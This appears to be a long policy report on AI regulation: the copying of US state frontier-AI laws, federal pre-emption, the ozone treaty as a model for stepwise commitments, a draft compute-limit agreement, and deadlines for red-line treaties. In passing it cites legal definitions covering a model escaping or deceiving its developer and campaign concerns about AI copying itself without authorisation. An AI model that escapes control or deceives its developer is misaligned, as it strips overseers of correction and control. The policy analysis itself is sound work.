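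The audit clause in the Illinois law probably comes from an older California bill, SB 1047. In nearly the same words, that bill would have required developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. The governor vetoed it, but legislators elsewhere could still copy from it.

A law that copies another law's definition also copies its gaps. California and Illinois both define an incident as "critical" if a model's escape or the theft of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) kills or injures someone, if a catastrophic risk comes true, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone, so under these laws a developer would probably have to report such an attack only if it met the deception test.

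*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers operate across the country. But Democrats run all three states, so Utah may be a better test of how far the rules can spread. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator there, withdrew a bill with similar duties in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

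### Federal attempts to override the states

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress could block state AI laws this way, much as some states stopped their cities from restricting smoking, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

Republicans first tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A second attempt, through another unrelated bill, also failed. Republican leaders then planned to add the measure to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

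President Trump tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Much of this work moved slowly, and by May 2026 parts of it had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of state laws (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*).

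In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

By then, Colorado had already replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI, the American law most similar to the EU's approach. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a new version that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed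 the original law in 2025.

The White House also sent Congress a plan in March 2026 that said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and local authorities would still decide where data centres could be built, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Republican states would also lose powers, and the law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat said in the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) that the plan could override parts of Texas's AI law.

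The frontier laws are so alike that they offer weak support for pre-emption, whose supporters argue that companies can't be expected to follow fifty sets of rules. Latham & Watkins told its clients that a company ready for California and New York would need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audits. Across all AI legislation, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

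Congress then began to copy the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and used the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define a catastrophe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft was stricter than any state law because it required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It took that number from state laws, which had taken it from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

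As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

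A freeze would end the copying among states, while a floor would let them keep adding to one another's laws. With a floor, though, courts might struggle to decide whether a state law or the federal one is stronger. For example, a federal law might require two audits a year, while Illinois requires one but also makes the company publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill's prospects are uncertain because the Democrats will have 56 seats, fewer than the 60 votes that most bills need to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

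### Evidence of copying in the wording

Shared wording is often the best evidence that similar laws were not written independently. Researchers can search for it automatically by breaking each text into short overlapping runs of words and counting how many runs two texts share.

The findings in California's SB 53 end with a 40-word sentence about the need for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". New York's amended law has the same sentence with "and" in place of one "but", and a separate Illinois bill has a version with "General Assembly" in place of "Legislature". Each shares 31 of the California sentence's 36 five-word sequences, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

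Other programs look for the longest well-matched passage, even if the two documents are mostly different. One common method, the Smith–Waterman algorithm, was devised to compare biological molecules. It adds points for each matching word and subtracts points for each changed, missing or extra one, then finds the pair of passages with the highest score. The method is useful when a legislature inserts a borrowed section into a much longer bill.

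Researchers looking for copying between laws have to discount standard legal phrases. SB 53 says that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, but so do thousands of unrelated American laws, in nearly identical words. Matching text also can't show who copied whom. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and if they had given the same draft to legislators in several states, the laws would match even if no legislator had read another state's version. The evidence for New York is better. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that Hochul approved the bill on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's.

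The method is much less useful for the EU and South Korea. Legislators there wrote in different languages and legal traditions, so they could have borrowed ideas without copying the wording.

### A model of who adopts next

To look for influence across many governments at once, researchers often use an event-history model, which estimates how quickly governments adopt a rule and what changes that speed. A common version is:

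hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βxᵢ + ρ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · yⱼ(t−1))

- *i* is the government that might adopt the rule, *j* is any other government, and *t* is the time period, often a year.
- *hᵢ(t)* is the adoption rate, or hazard: how likely government *i* is to adopt the rule per unit of time, given that it has not done so yet.
- *h₀(t)* is the baseline rate, which all governments share and which can rise or fall over time.
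- *exp* is the exponential function. It turns the sum in the brackets into a multiplier, so a sum of zero leaves the baseline unchanged.
- *xᵢ* is a characteristic of the government, such as its income or the size of its AI industry, and *β* measures how strongly that characteristic affects adoption.
- *yⱼ(t−1)* is 1 if government *j* had adopted the rule by the previous period and 0 if it had not.
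- *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that *j*'s choice has for *i*. The weights usually add up to 1.
- *Σⱼ* means adding up over all the other governments, so the whole sum is the weighted share that have already adopted.
- *ρ* measures how strongly that share affects adoption. If it is zero, other governments' choices make no difference.

Suppose a state has five neighbours with a weight of 0.2 each, and *ρ* is 0.7. If the number of neighbours with the law rises from one to three, the weighted share rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If nothing else changes, the adoption rate is multiplied by exp(0.7 × 0.4), or about 1.32. A rate of 0.10 per year would become about 0.132, and the chance of adopting within a year would rise from 9.5% to 12.4%.

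The answer depends heavily on the weights. A model that gave weight only to bordering states would miss the copying of SB 53 completely. California, New York and Illinois do not border one another, and none of their neighbours had a comparable law, so the weighted share was zero when New York and Illinois acted. Weights based on party control or the size of the technology industry would fit better. Even then, three adoptions are far too few for a reliable estimate of *ρ*.

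Common shocks are another problem. If an AI accident frightened twenty states, some would pass laws in the next session and others a year or two later. The early laws would seem to cause the later ones, even if no state had paid attention to another. The baseline rate accounts for a shock that affects every state equally, but not for one that mainly worries states with many data centres. The problem is worse when those states also have large weights for one another.

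A researcher can add a measure of each state's exposure to the shock as another characteristic, and can also rerun the model with randomly chosen neighbours in place of the real ones. If the random neighbours predict adoption equally well, the original result probably reflects shared timing.

The model also includes only enacted laws, so it would leave out the audit clause in SB 1047, a bill California never adopted.

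### Two studies from 2026

In August 2026, Faveri and Bhasin published *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, a study of governments' AI plans. They searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and found 95. They analysed the 74 national strategies that they could obtain in English, along with three regional ones from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They recorded which goals, methods and principles from their list appeared in each strategy, and counted these items by the strategies' year of publication.

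| What the strategy includes | National strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies focused on laws and regulation, so governments have agreed much more on promoting AI than on restricting it. National strategies matched their regional strategy most closely in Africa. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's text as a template.

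That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't always fit the order of events. Mauritius published a strategy in 2018, six years before the African Union did, so some of the influence may have gone the other way. Counts by year are also hard to compare, because 18 of the 74 strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017. An item can become more frequent simply because more governments published that year. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem and leave the causes of the similarities to later research.

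The second study, Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), tested for convergence more formally by comparing registers, which are public lists of the AI systems that governments use. Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and noted which of 23 fields, or kinds of information, each register includes. For every pair of registers, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fields both include divided by the number that at least one includes. It is 0 if the registers share no fields and 1 if their fields are identical.

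Das and Guha found no clear regional groups, although the most similar pair, Chile's and Colombia's registers, could suggest that neighbours copy one another. The next most similar pair was Mexico's register and a European database. The average similarity across 120 pairs was 0.53.

They also reasoned that if designs were spreading, registers from about the same time should be more alike. Pairs of registers that began within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for other pairs. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly shuffled the starting years among the registers and recalculated it. A gap at least that large appeared in about 18% of the shuffles, so the result is not statistically significant.

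The test does not rule out copying, because there are few registers to compare and a government that borrowed a design after three years would have counted as evidence against diffusion. Das and Guha add that similar designs would not prove borrowing either, since any list of AI systems has to name each system and the office responsible for it. Almost every register has fields for such basic details, but only two cover risks, and only the American one covers how people can appeal.

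Neither study can show how binding restrictions on AI developers spread, because neither sample contains any. The strategies are plans that governments can ignore, and the registers describe governments' own software. To study restrictions, researchers would need to compare laws clause by clause and include bills that failed or changed before taking effect. A dataset of only the final state laws would contain three sets of disclosure rules but omit the New York legislature's earlier vote to prohibit releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

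## Agreements built in steps, from weak duties to strong ones

New York's legislators weakened their AI law before it could take effect. The governments that protected the ozone layer instead began with rules that were easy to meet and tightened them for almost two decades, until industrial countries had stopped nearly all production of the chemicals that did most of the damage. Duties that governments adopt in steps, with the weaker or narrower ones first, are called *sequenced commitments*.

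People who want a binding agreement on AI often hope for a similar sequence. Governments would start by reporting serious incidents, then test models together, and only later limit what developers may train. This plan makes sense if the early steps make the later ones easier, but not if governments take the early steps only because they are easy.

### From spray cans to a phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway did the same at about that time. In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, capped its capacity to make CFCs and agreed to cut their use in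 spray cans by 30%.

Spray cans were easy to regulate first because manufacturers had cheap alternatives to CFCs. But the early rules divided governments once they began to negotiate a treaty. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, while the European Community proposed a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side proposed the rule it already had, which would cost it almost nothing. They could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 sets no limit on any chemical. Its parties promised "appropriate measures" and joint research, and governments agreed to keep negotiating a protocol.

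Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and tightened it twice in the next five years.

| Where governments agreed it | CFC consumption allowed, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | No limit |
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
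| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, none from 1996, apart from a few essential uses |

These limits applied to industrial countries. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer.

### How the Montreal text prepared for London

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990) allowed the treaty to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven governments had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it covered. Twelve governments had ratified by 17 October 1988, but none of the European Community's large economies was among them, so the twelve probably fell short of two-thirds. On 16 December the Community and seven of its members ratified together. When the protocol took effect,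 its members were 29 states and the Community, and together they accounted for 82% of CFC consumption, according to Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004).

The consumption test protected governments that ratified early, because none of them had to make cuts while most of their competitors carried on as before. Such a test can also let large countries block an agreement. Countries that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could have kept the protocol from taking effect, though no single country used that much. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no comparable test, so it could take effect even if no country that hosts a frontier developer ratified it.

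The ozone treaty made it expensive for countries to stay out by restricting their exports to members. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. They also had to list products containing CFCs and then ban imports of those products from non-members, and to consider a similar ban on goods made using CFCs.

A change in how consumption was calculated also discouraged exports to countries outside the treaty. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to those countries. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a country outside the treaty, its official consumption would be 100 tonnes instead of the 80 under the old rule, and it would have to cut more at home.

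Each new member shrank the market open to countries outside the agreement. Those countries gained nothing by waiting, because a government that joined late immediately had to meet every limit already in force. A country could keep trading without joining if the parties agreed that it fully complied with the limits.

Negotiators also scheduled governments to review the cuts in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, after panels of experts had reported. If the parties could not reach consensus, two-thirds of them could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, as long as that majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision would bind every party without ratification, normally six months after official notice.

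The default also favoured cuts. The 50% limit would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of the consumption, voted against it. Like the driftnet clause of 1989, this put the burden on governments that wanted to carry on as before.

The London meeting shows how much time the voting rule saved. The tighter limits on CFCs took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. Governments also added new chemicals in London, including the solvent methyl chloroform, and created a fund to help developing countries pay for alternatives. Those changes formed an amendment that needed ratification and took effect only in August 1992. It was the first of five such amendments, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

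The deeper cuts also had causes outside the treaty's design. By 1990 scientists had linked the Antarctic ozone losses to CFCs, and manufacturers were developing substitutes, so governments would probably have wanted to go further under any treaty. But the Montreal text let them act quickly once they wanted to, and made staying outside the treaty less attractive.

### High compliance and shallow duties

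In the early 1990s, several scholars of international relations and law observed that governments kept most of their treaty promises even though they were rarely punished for breaking them. The scholars concluded that enforcement mattered little. They thought governments mostly broke promises because the wording was vague, they lacked the means to comply, or economic and social changes were beyond their control. They argued that clearer rules, technical help and shared information would solve most of these problems.

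Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which promises to make. Governments can therefore keep a near-perfect record by promising little more than they would have done anyway. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras, which have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music.

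Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's *depth* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, and showed why with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. With an interest rate of 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. A cut of about 37% needs the threat of permanent retaliation, and no threat of retaliation can protect a larger cut.

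Downs and colleagues counted the Montreal Protocol as shallow because most of the reductions in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. But the treaty could still have prompted those reductions, since governments had published the cuts in September 1987 and companies that expected it to take effect had reason to act early. Even if the 1987 duties were shallow, the cuts agreed in London and Copenhagen went much further. Their argument therefore works better as a warning against judging a sequence by its first step than as an objection to starting with an easy one.

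The protocol also had some enforcement from the start because it penalised countries for staying out, although the parties still had to work out what to do about members that cheated. Downs and colleagues found that enforcement of world trade rules grew stronger as countries' commitments deepened. Under the old rules, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the verdict. When governments agreed to much larger cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they removed that veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

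Rules on oil pollution from ships show that the kind of duty matters as well. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where few people could see violations. Discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast water tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Ports could turn away tankers without the right certificate, and a single day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

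### A small deep group or a large shallow one

If reluctant countries would weaken a treaty, the willing ones may do better to start without them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this possibility in 1996 and developed it in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* in 1998. They argued that organisations that start with a few committed members and admit others later tend to reach deeper cooperation than those that start large. Their 1996 article describes a broad agreement in which Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a plan against marine pollution by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

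Suppose ten countries together emit 1,000 units of a pollutant. Five are willing to halve their emissions, and the other five will accept only a 10% cut. The table compares the total reduction when every country emits 100 units with the total reduction when the willing countries emit 10 each and the reluctant ones 190 each.

| Agreement | Reduction if emissions are evenly spread | Reduction if the reluctant countries emit 95% |
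|---|---|---|
| The five willing countries cut by half | 250 | 25 |
| All ten cut by 10% | 100 | 100 |
| All ten join, but each has its own limit | 300 | 120 |
| The willing start, and the others later join and cut by half | 500 | 500 |

When emissions are evenly spread, the willing countries cut more by themselves than all ten do under a weak common rule. The weak common rule cuts four times as much as the small group does when the reluctant countries emit nearly everything. Starting with the small group works best if the others join later on the same terms, but then something has to make them accept a cut they first refused.

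Gilligan's case for broad membership depends on each country having its own limit. When all members must follow the same rule, a reluctant country weakens the rule for everyone. With separate limits, a reluctant country doesn't weaken the others' limits, and its membership can even lead them to do more.

Gilligan illustrates this with five countries that bargain over pollution. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cuts the total to about 3.5, and a treaty among all five cuts it to about 2.2. The four reduce their combined emissions further in the larger treaty, from about 1.5 units to 0.8, because the fifth country now gives them something in return.

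In this model, the fifth country would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that there is no treaty unless every invited country accepts, which he acknowledges is a limitation. Real treaties rarely work this way, so such a country needs another reason to join, such as Montreal's trade limits.

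Gilligan cites the protocol as a treaty without identical limits, since its members could emit different amounts. But industrial countries all had to cut by the same percentage, and Gilligan describes another model in which equal percentage cuts do produce a trade-off between breadth and depth. The negotiators avoided the trade-off mainly by giving developing countries a later timetable.

Later research suggests that the order of steps matters. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups struggle to agree on deep rules in their first trade agreement, but expect no such problem in follow-up agreements. According to *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a trade-off between breadth and depth can also appear later, when an organisation that decides by consensus takes in more members. The world trade system increased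 trade among its members most when it had the fewest members.

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the usual trade-off between depth and participation too simple, because agreements can differ in several kinds of depth, including how specific they are. For instance, an AI treaty could have precise reporting duties but no limits on training.

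### Incident reports, shared tests, then limits

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, so the countries willing to act on AI are largely different from the ones that matter most, as in the example where the reluctant countries emit 95% of the pollution. A deep agreement among the willing countries would restrain very little frontier development, so the early steps are worthwhile mainly if they bring in the United States and China.

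Incident reporting would be the easiest step, since the EU and three American states have already passed laws that require it. An international duty would mostly add the exchange of those reports between governments. It would therefore be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it would require little of governments beyond what they would do without it. It could still help later negotiators, who would know more about what goes wrong and how often.

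Shared evaluation would come next. Governments would agree on tests for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and accept or reproduce one another's results. Negotiators could then use these tests to define a threshold, which might help them finish the work on thresholds that ministers began at Seoul.

With a capability threshold, a developer whose model reached an agreed score would have to stop training it or add safeguards. Other governments would then want verification that the developer had done so. Verification is usually introduced together with the limits, but the ozone negotiators started measuring sooner. Each new party had three months to report how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals it had made, imported and exported in 1986, because nobody could calculate 80% of the 1986 level without those figures.

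The closest equivalent for AI would be a register of advanced chips and their locations. Governments could start one alongside incident reporting, when it would not yet restrict anyone. If they wait until they are ready to set limits, they will have to build the register just when the countries with the most chips have the strongest reason to resist it.

The ozone treaty's entry-into-force test would be hard to copy for AI. If negotiators required ratification by countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block the treaty alone, since it has far more than a third. If they lowered the threshold enough to prevent this, the treaty could take effect without the United States, where it would matter most. Weighting votes on tighter rules by computing power would create the same problem.

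### A draft that starts with Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further than most proposals because it would stop progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. The institute, an American organisation, expects such AI to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. The group has also written a plan that builds up to the agreement in stages.

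Under the final agreement, the amount of calculation used to train a model would determine what its developer may do:

- Below 10²² calculations, developers could train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a model.

The 10²⁴ ceiling is a hundredth of the level at which duties begin under California's law. It would leave existing models in use but rule out new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models trained with roughly four and five times as much compute as the ceiling allows.

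Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. No one could keep computing power equal to more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, governments could use tamper-resistant devices built into the chips to monitor what the chips were doing, and then allow more uses with fewer inspections.

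Membership would also grow in steps. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and they would bring in other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If these rough guesses are right, the two governments would have little time to widen the group.

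The draft is a small, deep agreement of the kind that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended, but they had in mind the countries most committed to cooperation. Scher and colleagues chose the two countries with the most to restrict, because frontier developers are based there. The agreement therefore has to begin with governments that may not want it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

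They also point out that developers keep finding ways to get more capable models out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed ceiling on computation allows more capable models every year. The ozone negotiators did not have this difficulty, because a tonne of CFCs did the same damage in 1998 as in 1988. To slow this down, the draft would also ban some research on training methods. Such research is harder to monitor than chips because a few people with ordinary computers can do it out of sight, much as tanker crews could discharge oil at sea unseen.

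### When the costs begin

Incident reporting would place little burden on the United States and China. A report might embarrass a company or reveal a weakness that a rival could exploit, but officials could leave out the most sensitive details. Shared evaluation would be a greater burden, because foreign testers with access to an unreleased model might steal it or learn how it works, and a developer could lose weeks waiting for results. The burden would stay modest as long as a bad result had no consequences.

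The large sacrifices would begin when a test result could stop a company from training or releasing a model. The US government showed in June 2026 that it was willing to restrict American models on its own. Under a treaty, it would have to do so whenever an agreed test required it, even if it thought China was about to catch up. Verification could require some sacrifices earlier, because the two governments would have to let inspectors into their data centres before either could trust the other to respect a limit.

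A government's acceptance of incident reporting and shared tests would therefore be very weak evidence that it would accept a threshold. It could take both steps in good faith, have an excellent record of compliance, and still refuse the threshold.

The ozone agreements got past this point partly because refrigerator buyers did not care which chemical kept their food cold, so a ban took little from them once manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs. Frontier AI customers pay for the capability itself, which a threshold would limit. Letting people keep using existing models, as Scher and colleagues propose, would protect companies' current income but not the advances their investors have paid for.

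## What deadlines do

Industrial countries had to stop making most CFCs by 1996, and manufacturers could plan for the change because the date was law. People have set deadlines for AI agreements too, but governments can miss most of them without consequences. How much pressure a deadline puts on a government depends on what happens if there is no agreement by then.

### Four kinds of date

| Kind of date | Example | What happens if governments still disagree on the day |
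|---|---|---|
| Target for finishing talks | The end of 2026, for a treaty on autonomous weapons | Nothing |
| Date on which a law applies | 2 August 2026, as first planned for the EU's duties on high-risk AI | The duties begin |
| Date for review | 1990, for the ozone treaty's cuts | The existing rule stays |
| Date on which a ban starts unless something is shown | 30 June 1992, in the first driftnet resolution | The ban begins |

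A target leaves the status quo in place, so it favours governments that don't want a rule. They can miss it by doing nothing.

The date on which a law applies has the opposite effect, because opponents have to get another law passed before that date. But it doesn't shift the burden of proof, since lawmakers judged the harm when they passed the law, and its duties begin regardless of what anyone has learned since.

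A review date only requires officials to look at a rule again. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission must consider once a year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. If the Commission can't decide, the list stays as it is, so anyone who wants a change still has to make the case for it.

Only a conditional ban, like the one on driftnets, makes doubt count against a practice. Suppose governments study ten risky practices and agree that three are harmful and two are safe, but can't agree about the other five. If they ban only the practices they agree are harmful, three stop. If a ban on all ten starts on a fixed date, except for those they agree are safe, eight stop on the same evidence.

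A conditional ban gives a country that profits from a practice a reason to speed up the research. But governments have to agree to the condition before they know how the evidence will turn out, and those that expect to lose have good reason to refuse.

The best-known AI dates are all targets or dates on which laws apply. An OpenAI rule quoted by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits, is closer to a conditional ban. For models with a critical level of cyberattack ability, it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. A model's ability, rather than a date, triggers the halt. OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough, whereas Japan needed other governments' agreement to keep using driftnets.

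### The last thirty seconds

Deadlines strongly affect when people agree. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker examined when pairs of people struck deals in laboratory experiments. The two players bargained anonymously at separate computers and had about ten minutes to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a cash prize. If the players had not agreed when time ran out, neither got anything.

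Nearly half of the deals came in the last 30 seconds. Some pairs waited too long and got no prize. The rush at the end was more consistent than the terms of the deals, which varied with features such as the size of each player's prize.

Outside the laboratory, people also tend to reach agreement close to a deadline. In a sample of court cases that Williams reported in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

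*Optimism, deadline effect, and stochastic deadlines* attributes the delay to overconfidence. If whoever makes the final offer will get nearly everything, and each player thinks they have an 80% chance of making it, each expects about 80 of the 100 tickets. No division can give both players that much, so they wait. In the paper's model, the delay disappears if the deadline could fall at any moment and the players can make offers very often, because they then have no known final moment to wait for.

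A tighter deadline doesn't necessarily change what people agree to. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019) varied the time pressure on bargainers in a setting designed to suggest a split of two-thirds to one-third. First proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar at every level of pressure.

Governments often settle at the last minute too. The delegates in Geneva were still changing their mandate in the early hours of the final morning. But the experiments are a poor guide to whether governments will agree at all, because both players in the laboratory lost everything if they missed the deadline. Russia lost nothing by refusing to negotiate a treaty in Geneva, since it preferred having no treaty. The players also could not extend their time, while the governments in Geneva knew they could agree to keep talking.

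A conference with a fixed closing date will probably produce some text at the last minute. How strict that text is depends on what the most reluctant governments would lose without it. If Karagözoğlu and Kocher's result applies to diplomats, the consensus rule weakened the Geneva text more than the late hour did.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. The campaign urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions on AI uses and behaviour too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the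 Paris Call, organised the campaign with The Future Society, another non-profit, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

The campaign does not endorse a particular list of red lines. Its examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. It chose 2026 as the deadline because it expected governments to have less room to act later. It cited a forecast that AI might be able to copy itself and spread across the internet on its own by 2027.

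The red-lines campaign gave governments fifteen months, which is very short for a treaty but not impossible. The landmine ban was ready to sign fourteen months after Canada proposed it. However, Canada's foreign minister had the authority to call a conference, while the campaign's organisers could only ask governments to act, and governments had never promised to meet the deadline.

The campaign also suggested interim steps, hoping that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The 86 countries that signed the summit's statement made no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer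 scientist who had signed the red-lines call, still thought it important that governments had made any commitments at all. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the commitments as generic promises and thought the American signature showed that the industry approved.

Next, the campaign wanted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, to produce a list of clear and verifiable red lines. When Guterres later described the meeting's value, he stressed that 111 participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

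The campaign wanted one of two outcomes by the end of the year: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations on red lines, or a statement in which willing governments launched treaty talks. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call launched such talks. The closest result was the October vote in which 163 governments supported negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples of a red line. But governments had been working towards those negotiations for more than a decade, so the campaign can take little credit for the vote.

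The call's main demand was for an agreement to be in operation by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Even if every step of the campaign's plan had succeeded, governments would only have begun negotiations by then.

The date may still have helped the organisers get attention. They say they have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months, and that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each one. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same campaign convened all the workshops.

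### A framework within a year

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN members to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

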